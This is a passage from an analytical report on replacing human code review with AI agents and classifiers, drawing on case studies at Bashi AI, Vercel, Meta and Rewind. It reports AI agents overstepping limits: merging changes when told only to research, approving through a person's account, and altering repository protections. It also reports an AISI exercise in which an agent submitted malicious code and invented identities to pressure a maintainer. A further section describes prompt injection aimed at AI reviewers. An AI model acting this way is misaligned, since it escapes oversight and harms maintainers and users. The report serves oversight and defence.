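When a team restores human approval, a person also has to be the one who gives it. The 71 merges at Bashi AI whose only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account followed the process the team intended. An agent reviewed a colleague's change, checked that the tests had passed on the current version, and submitted the approval. From 28 September to 16 October, agents submitted all the approvals that the lead's account gave to colleagues' changes, 86 changes in total. Many of these changes showed signs that an agent had also written them, so GitHub showed one person checking another's work when agents may have done both.

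| Question | What Bashi AI could show |
|---|---|
| Which account approved which version, and when? | GitHub records it |
| Did tests pass on that version before the merge? | GitHub records it |
| Did an agent submit the approval? | Only through session transcripts, which the agent software deletes after about 30 days |
| Were the repository's protections on at the time? | Only through transcripts and the team's own change log |
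| Who decided to accept the change? | Nothing |
| Did anyone read the code? | Nothing, except what engineers said when asked |

Manji made some of the decisions in those 71 cases himself, so he does not conclude that they were all made without a human. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production. He expects an auditor to attribute their approvals to him, but no auditor has examined them yet.

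Written instructions did not keep the agents within their authority. In August, an agent told only to research and report merged two changes. The team later wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents but had no mechanism to enforce 35 of them. Agents also made every change to the repository's protections that Manji found in the transcripts.

He recommends giving agents their own accounts, but this isn't enough on GitHub, where any account that can open a change can also review one. The team should therefore require approval from a designated code owner and list only people as owners. It should also let only people change the protections, and record each decision somewhere agents can't write. Bashi AI had not tried these measures when the study ended.

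The study has a single author, who directed the agents himself, but the problem arises wherever an agent can use a person's account. For changes that no human reviews, the clearest record is an approval from the gate's own account that lists the model, prompt, risk class and threshold in force. An auditor can then see that a machine approved the change and ask for evidence that the gate is reliable enough to do so.

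### Whether compliance frameworks require a human reader

Vercel argues that compliance frameworks require a well-defined process for managing changes, "not specifically manual peer review". This is true of some frameworks but not all.

| Framework | Applies to | What it asks of change approval |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Service companies that have an outside auditor report on their controls | Criterion CC8.1 expects a company to authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way |
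| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Companies listed in the US | Section 404 requires management to assess the controls over financial reporting each year, and doesn't mention code review |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Organisations that handle payment-card data | Authorised parties must approve production changes, and custom software needs a security review before release |
| SLSA | Software producers who want to show that nobody has tampered with their code | At the strictest source level, two trusted persons must agree to each change to a protected branch |

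Vercel's reading of SOC 2 is sound. Manji reads the criterion the same way, and says that Bashi AI itself chose to offer a second person's approval as its evidence. Auditors test the controls a company says it operates, so a company that has described a second reader for every change must revise that description before it ends review. Otherwise, it will be violating its own control.

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, too, auditors usually test how a company controls changes to the programs that produce its financial figures, and the company has some freedom in designing those controls. But an error in those programs can end up in published accounts, which may be why Meta keeps such code out of RADAR.

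PCI DSS fits the claim only partly. It allows automated security review. If the review is manual, someone other than the author must do it and management must approve the result. But every production change also needs documented approval from authorised parties. A manager might give this approval in advance for a whole risk class, but the company should ask its assessor whether that counts before relying on it.

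SLSA's strictest source level contradicts the claim. It requires two trusted people to agree to a change, and SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an AI reviewer can't be one of them. A team can end human review and still meet the lower levels.

Even where no framework requires a second reader, someone has to authorise the change. Ona treats the engineer's merge as that authorisation, and Stark calls it the traceable approval for SOC 2. Similarly, at Rewind, the person who merges an agent-written change becomes its accountable engineer. Both arrangements depend on a person performing the merge. At Bashi AI, agents issued at least 262 of the 317 merges made through the lead's account from 28 September on. Someone who merges code without reading it can accept responsibility for it but can't vouch for what it does, so the person who owns the gate's rules should also be answerable for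 its decisions.

Vercel also argues that its classifier improves the audit trail, because every change now has a written rationale, whereas 52% of the old approvals had no comment. A rationale helps explain a decision but doesn't show that it was right, since a model can produce a convincing rationale for a wrong verdict. Rewind went further and wrote a risk assessment with 13 ways its system could fail, including a model upgrade that makes its verdicts less reliable and suppressions that hide a real problem. After accounting for its safeguards, the company rated every risk low or minimal. An outside auditor could test those ratings against recent audit results and the share of planted faults that Rewind's reviewers catch.

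## What still gets through

A team that calibrates its checks and keeps auditing them will still merge some faulty changes. A human reviewer would have caught some of those faults and missed others. Some do no harm until many changes have accumulated. Calibration also can't measure the risk from someone trying to get a harmful change through.

### Faults that people catch and gates miss

A gate checks code against something written down, such as a test, a rule or a task description. It can therefore pass a change that works perfectly and is no use to anyone. *Merged, Not Measured*, the September 2026 study of performance fixes, describes a change that Copilot proposed to a project called Thoth. In simplified form, it did this:

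```python
# before
import heavy_library

# after
def on_command(command):
    if command == "INIT":
        import heavy_library
```

According to the change's description, loading time fell from about 170 milliseconds to 13, so a test of loading time would have passed the change. The maintainer judged it not worth making. He replied that "there is always an INIT", so every session would still load the library, only slightly later.

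Design faults also get past tests. In GitButler, a program for managing code versions, each item in a list of branches looked up the user's name and email separately. Copilot wrote a 140-line service that stored both for 30 seconds, and a test that confirmed a second request used the stored copy. The maintainer closed the change within 90 minutes because the project already had a system for storing such results. An AI reviewer that searched the whole repository might have found that system, but a test of the new service couldn't show that the service was unnecessary. Maintainers in METR's study also rejected patches that passed tests but had poor code quality.

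Access rules are more dangerous because they often depend on facts about the business. Suppose the online shop asks an agent to let support staff issue refunds:

```python
def can_refund(user):
    return user.role == "support"
```

The tests confirm that support staff can issue refunds and warehouse staff can't, and a scanner finds no missing permission check. But the reviewer knows that an outside firm answers customers at night, that its employees also have the "support" role, and that their contract forbids them to handle money. If nobody had read the change, the shop might not have noticed the problem until refunds issued by the firm's employees showed up in its accounts.

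### Faults that both miss

Other faults survive because the code looks right and no test uses the input that would expose them. One merged fix in *Merged, Not Measured* changed how a library checks permissions when one role inherits from another. Afterwards, a failed condition in the inheriting role could hide a permission that the parent role granted. This simplified version uses roles from the shop:

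```python
# before: either rule can allow the refund
def allowed(role, order):
    rules = [role.rule, role.parent.rule]
    return any(rule(order) for rule in rules if rule)

# after: only the nearest rule counts
def allowed(role, order):
    rule = role.rule or role.parent.rule
    return rule(order)
```

Support staff may refund any order under £50. Shift leads inherit that permission and may also refund any order placed during their own shift. Before the change, a shift lead could refund a £20 order from the previous day. Now she can't, because the code stops after the shift-lead rule and never checks the support rule. The two versions differ only when the shift-lead rule doesn't allow a refund but the support rule does, and the tests don't cover that case.

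The researchers found such faults by generating tests for the changed lines, running them on the old and new code, and comparing the outputs. In 14 of 30 merged fixes, the new code changed behaviour in a way its description didn't mention. In 10 of those 14, the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs the function was meant to handle. The 30 fixes were not a random sample, so these figures aren't a general fault rate. A team could use the same comparison as a gate for any change that isn't supposed to affect behaviour.

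Code can be merged without anyone reading it, so a careful reader might have caught some of these faults. Another fix in the study was meant to stop wavesurfer.js, an audio library, from repeating a calculation. It compares the current audio with a saved copy but never saves one, so the calculation still runs every time. The owner merged the 19-line fix four minutes after opening it.

Meta's only evidence that reviewers would have missed the faults RADAR let through is a footnote in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*. According to the footnote, experts examined every incident and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". Meta probably means that no reviewer would have detected them. Read literally, the quote means only that no reviewer did, which would be unsurprising for changes that merged without human review.

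On that reading, the judgement deserves some weight. People who know about a fault tend to find it obvious, so hindsight should have pushed the experts towards saying a reviewer would have caught it, but they concluded the opposite. However, Meta doesn't report how many incidents there were, how many experts judged each one, whether they agreed, or whether they imagined a hurried reviewer or a careful one. The experts were also assessing a system their own company had built and wanted to expand.

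The number of incidents also limits the conclusion. If there were about 11, as Meta's 2023 incident rate suggests, and the experts were right about all of them, reviewers might still catch as many as 24% of such incidents in future. Review can also prevent an incident without anyone spotting its cause. When Meta tested adding a reviewer, authors abandoned more of their risky changes. A fairer test would mix the changes that caused incidents with similar harmless ones, hide the outcomes from a fresh group of reviewers, and count how many of each kind they block.

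Vercel reports that a human reviewer missed a problem in a change to a redirect in its site's middleware, the code that handles a request before the page loads. The classifier had marked the change high risk, and the reviewer approved and merged it. It then caused the only incident that led to a rollback during the experiment.

The classifier recognised that the dangerous change was of a risky kind, but it didn't identify the fault, and it gave at least 261 changes the same label in the second phase alone. Vercel's conclusion that the classifier caught the change and the human let it through therefore overstates what the classifier did. The warning also seems to have done little to stop hurried approvals. Vercel counted 11.9% of approvals of high-risk changes as rubber stamps, compared with 12.4% before. The incident shows that a dangerous change can pass human review, but one case isn't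 enough to estimate how often reviewers miss such faults.

### Harm that builds up over many changes

In March, an agent writes the shop's rule for returns. In June, another agent needs the same rule for reminder emails and writes its own version:

```python
# March, in the returns folder
def can_return(days, opened):
    return days <= 30 and not opened

# June, in the emails folder
def still_returnable(order):
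    return order.age_in_days < 31 and not order.opened
```

The two functions agree for any whole number of days. In September, the shop extends the return period to 60 days and an agent updates only the first function. The website now accepts returns on day 45, while the emails tell customers they are too late. Each change did what its author intended and passed its tests.

*More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents often ignore existing code and write new functions that do the same job with different code. Reviewers reacted neutrally or positively to these changes, so human review might not stop the duplication. A tool that searches for copied text would also miss the shop's second function, because it shares little text with the first.

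Agent-written code can also make later work harder. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested this with 1,377 tasks from four coding benchmarks and four models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5:

1. They deleted the bodies of the functions that the original task would later change.
2. An agent rewrote them, and the researchers kept only versions that passed all the tests of existing behaviour and had not already solved the original task.
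3. The same model then attempted the original task twice, once on its own version of the code and once on the human version.

The agents did worse on agent-written code than on human code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. They did better in three and tied in one. When only one of the two attempts succeeded, it was the attempt on human code 64% of the time. Small differences in how the code validated inputs and handled errors predicted the failures better than standard measures of complexity, which generally didn't explain them. A gate that limits complexity therefore probably wouldn't prevent this kind of harm.

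The experiment has some limits. It included only one run of each combination per task, the models date from 2025 or early 2026, and no humans attempted the follow-on tasks. The projects are also public, so the models may have memorised the original code and its fix, which would favour the human version.

Gradual slowdowns can accumulate too, even when a team has performance tests. For rsbuild, a tool that packages web applications, Copilot wrote a test that requires a function to finish within 100 milliseconds. The existing code took about 0.04 milliseconds, so its running time could double 11 times and the test would still pass.

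A fix can also speed up code on large inputs but slow it down on common ones. In *Merged, Not Measured*, eight of the 30 merged fixes were slower than the old code at one or more of the three input sizes tested. One fix made a search 4.8 times as fast on 600 items but 9% slower on four. If the shop's customers mostly have a few orders each, several such fixes could make the site slower overall, even though each was faster in a benchmark.

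### Why reverts don't show this harm

Harm that accumulates over several changes often can't be fixed by reverting one of them. Reverting the shop's September update would make the emails and the website match again, but both would give the wrong return period. The team will correct the email function instead, so the revert count will stay at zero.

Xia and Miller found that, after merging, later commits fixed bugs in agent-written lines at a 51% higher rate than in human-written lines. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines. The estimated revert rate was 42% higher for agent-written lines, but the uncertainty ranged from 43% lower to about three and a half times as high. Reverts were too rare in the 13 months of data from 182 repositories to show whether agent-written lines are reverted more often.

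When the share of agent-written code in a project rose by 10 percentage points, the odds that a commit in the following month was a correction rose by about 8%. This association doesn't isolate the effect of ending review. Meta acknowledges that its revert and incident rates don't capture all harm, since engineers may fix a fault without recording an incident.

A team has to follow trends across releases to find accumulated harm. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) proposes comparing how quickly signs of poor maintainability increase when people develop a project versus when agents do. The shop has no human-written version of its codebase for comparison, but it can track duplicated functions, repeated bug fixes and page speed. Since complexity measures explained so little in Patel and colleagues' experiment, the shop should also test directly whether its code is getting harder to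 change. Every few months, it could give the same coding model a similar task on an old copy of the code and on the current one.

Such a test needs to start from code that agents have already changed. In an example from *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), an agent solves a task when it starts from the developers' code but fails when it starts from its own, because it reuses its earlier faulty logic. A benchmark that starts every task from human-written code can't reveal this problem.

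### Code that nobody has read

When review ends, engineers see less of the code that their colleagues and the agents write. At Vercel, the average reviewer went from reviewing 13 changes a week to just over five. This reduced the workload, as Vercel says, but it also gave each reviewer about eight fewer chances a week to learn how part of the system works. Some teams there kept reviewing low-risk changes to share knowledge.

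Meta reports that a network analysis found the trade-off between efficiency and shared knowledge "currently favorable", because RADAR handles different kinds of changes from those people usually review. Meta warns that this may change as RADAR covers more code, and it publishes no figures from the analysis. The explanation is plausible for a tidied list of imports, from which reviewers would learn little, but much less plausible for a new refund system.

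None of the published rollouts tested how quickly engineers lose the ability to repair code they haven't read, and nobody else seems to have measured it. Engineers still need that ability. In Xia and Miller's data, people made more than half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines. An engineer who has never seen the code must first work out what it does, possibly during an outage.

A team can check for this before an outage happens. Once a quarter, it could plant a fault in a test copy of some code that merged unread, then measure how long the code's owner takes to find and repair it. If the owner can't find and repair the fault without the coding agent, the team depends on that agent being available and right. The team could then require a person to read a sample of changes in each area, or have the owner make some of them by hand.

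### Deliberate harm

An AI reviewer reads the comments and description of a change as well as its code. Any of this text can contain instructions meant to sway the reviewer, sometimes in characters that people can't see. Vercel removes the invisible characters and gives its classifier no tools, so a misled classifier can only label a change. But Vercel cites a 2025 study by Carlini and colleagues in which attacks got past 12 published defences 71% to 100% of the time.

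An attacker would try to get a high-risk change labelled low risk, so Vercel understates the danger when it describes the worst outcome of a successful attack as one low-risk change getting automatic approval. Vercel's fixed rules on protected files and untrusted authors are a better defence, because no text in a change can override them. An attacker who controlled a trusted engineer's account would still get past the rule on authors.

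A human reviewer stopped one deliberate attack by an AI agent in July 2026. The agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and invented online identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed the attack in August. It was the most serious case in a cybersecurity exercise in which, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions during 10 of 122 runs. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

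The conditions were unusual because AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. One refusal also doesn't show that maintainers would usually catch such code. AISI describes the margin in several cases as narrow and dependent on human vigilance.

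A team learns little about attacks like these by calibrating on ordinary changes. A bad-pass rate is an average over the changes that people and agents happen to submit, whereas an attacker looks for one that will pass. Suppose a gate misses 2% of harmful changes. If an attacker prepares 100 versions and the gate's results for them are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one will pass, and three thousand clean audits would not lower that risk. The attacker may be able to test the versions on a private copy of the same model, so the team would see only the successful submission in its log.

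A team therefore has to test separately for deliberate harm by having people try to defeat the gates in a safe copy of the system. It also needs limits that still apply when a gate fails. For example, code that merges unread should not have access to passwords, payments or customer data.

### Calculating the remaining risk

For ordinary faults, a team can estimate the remaining risk by multiplying three numbers:

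expected harm = number of unreviewed changes × bad-pass rate × average harm from a bad change

Vercel's figures give a rough example, using reverts in place of bad passes. If 58% of its 400 weekly changes merge without review, 232 changes go unreviewed each week. Vercel observed no reverts among 671 changes, but at the upper bound of 0.57% it could expect about 1.3 a week, or 69 a year. Reading all 232 changes at 15 minutes each would take 58 hours a week. If a typical revert takes a few hours of work, ending review saves time even at the upper bound. But if one revert in 100 followed a serious leak of customer data, Vercel could expect about two such leaks every three years at that bound.

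Human review carries some risk too. Vercel's baseline revert rate of 1.7%, from when a person had to approve every change, would mean about seven reverts a week at the current volume. The low-risk changes that people reviewed are a closer comparison. Two of those 513 changes were reverted, and at that rate 232 reviewed changes a week would produce 0.9 reverts, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 3.3. That overlaps with the range for unreviewed changes, zero to 1.3, so neither arrangement is clearly riskier.

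The calculation is more useful when a team does it separately for each risk class. Suppose the shop's everyday reviewers would catch 60% of the bad changes that its gates let through, and each review takes 15 minutes.

| | Help pages | Customer exports |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a year | 5,000 | 50 |
| Bad-pass rate | 1% | 5% |
| Average harm from a bad change | £40 | £20,000 |
| Expected harm without review | £2,000 | £50,000 |
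| Expected harm with review | £800 | £20,000 |
| Time spent on review | 1,250 hours | 12.5 hours |

An hour of review would prevent about £1 of harm on help pages and £2,400 on exports. The shop should keep reviewing exports, but that still leaves £20,000 of expected harm a year, so it also needs better gates or less personal data in the files. It should state the worst plausible harm from one bad export beside the expected figure, because an average may not show the risk of a rare disaster.

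The formula leaves out faults that auditors also miss, though incidents and later bug fixes give some idea of the damage those faults do. The shop has no rate for deliberate attacks to put into the formula, so it should record which attacks it has tried, which succeeded, and what an attacker could reach if a gate failed.
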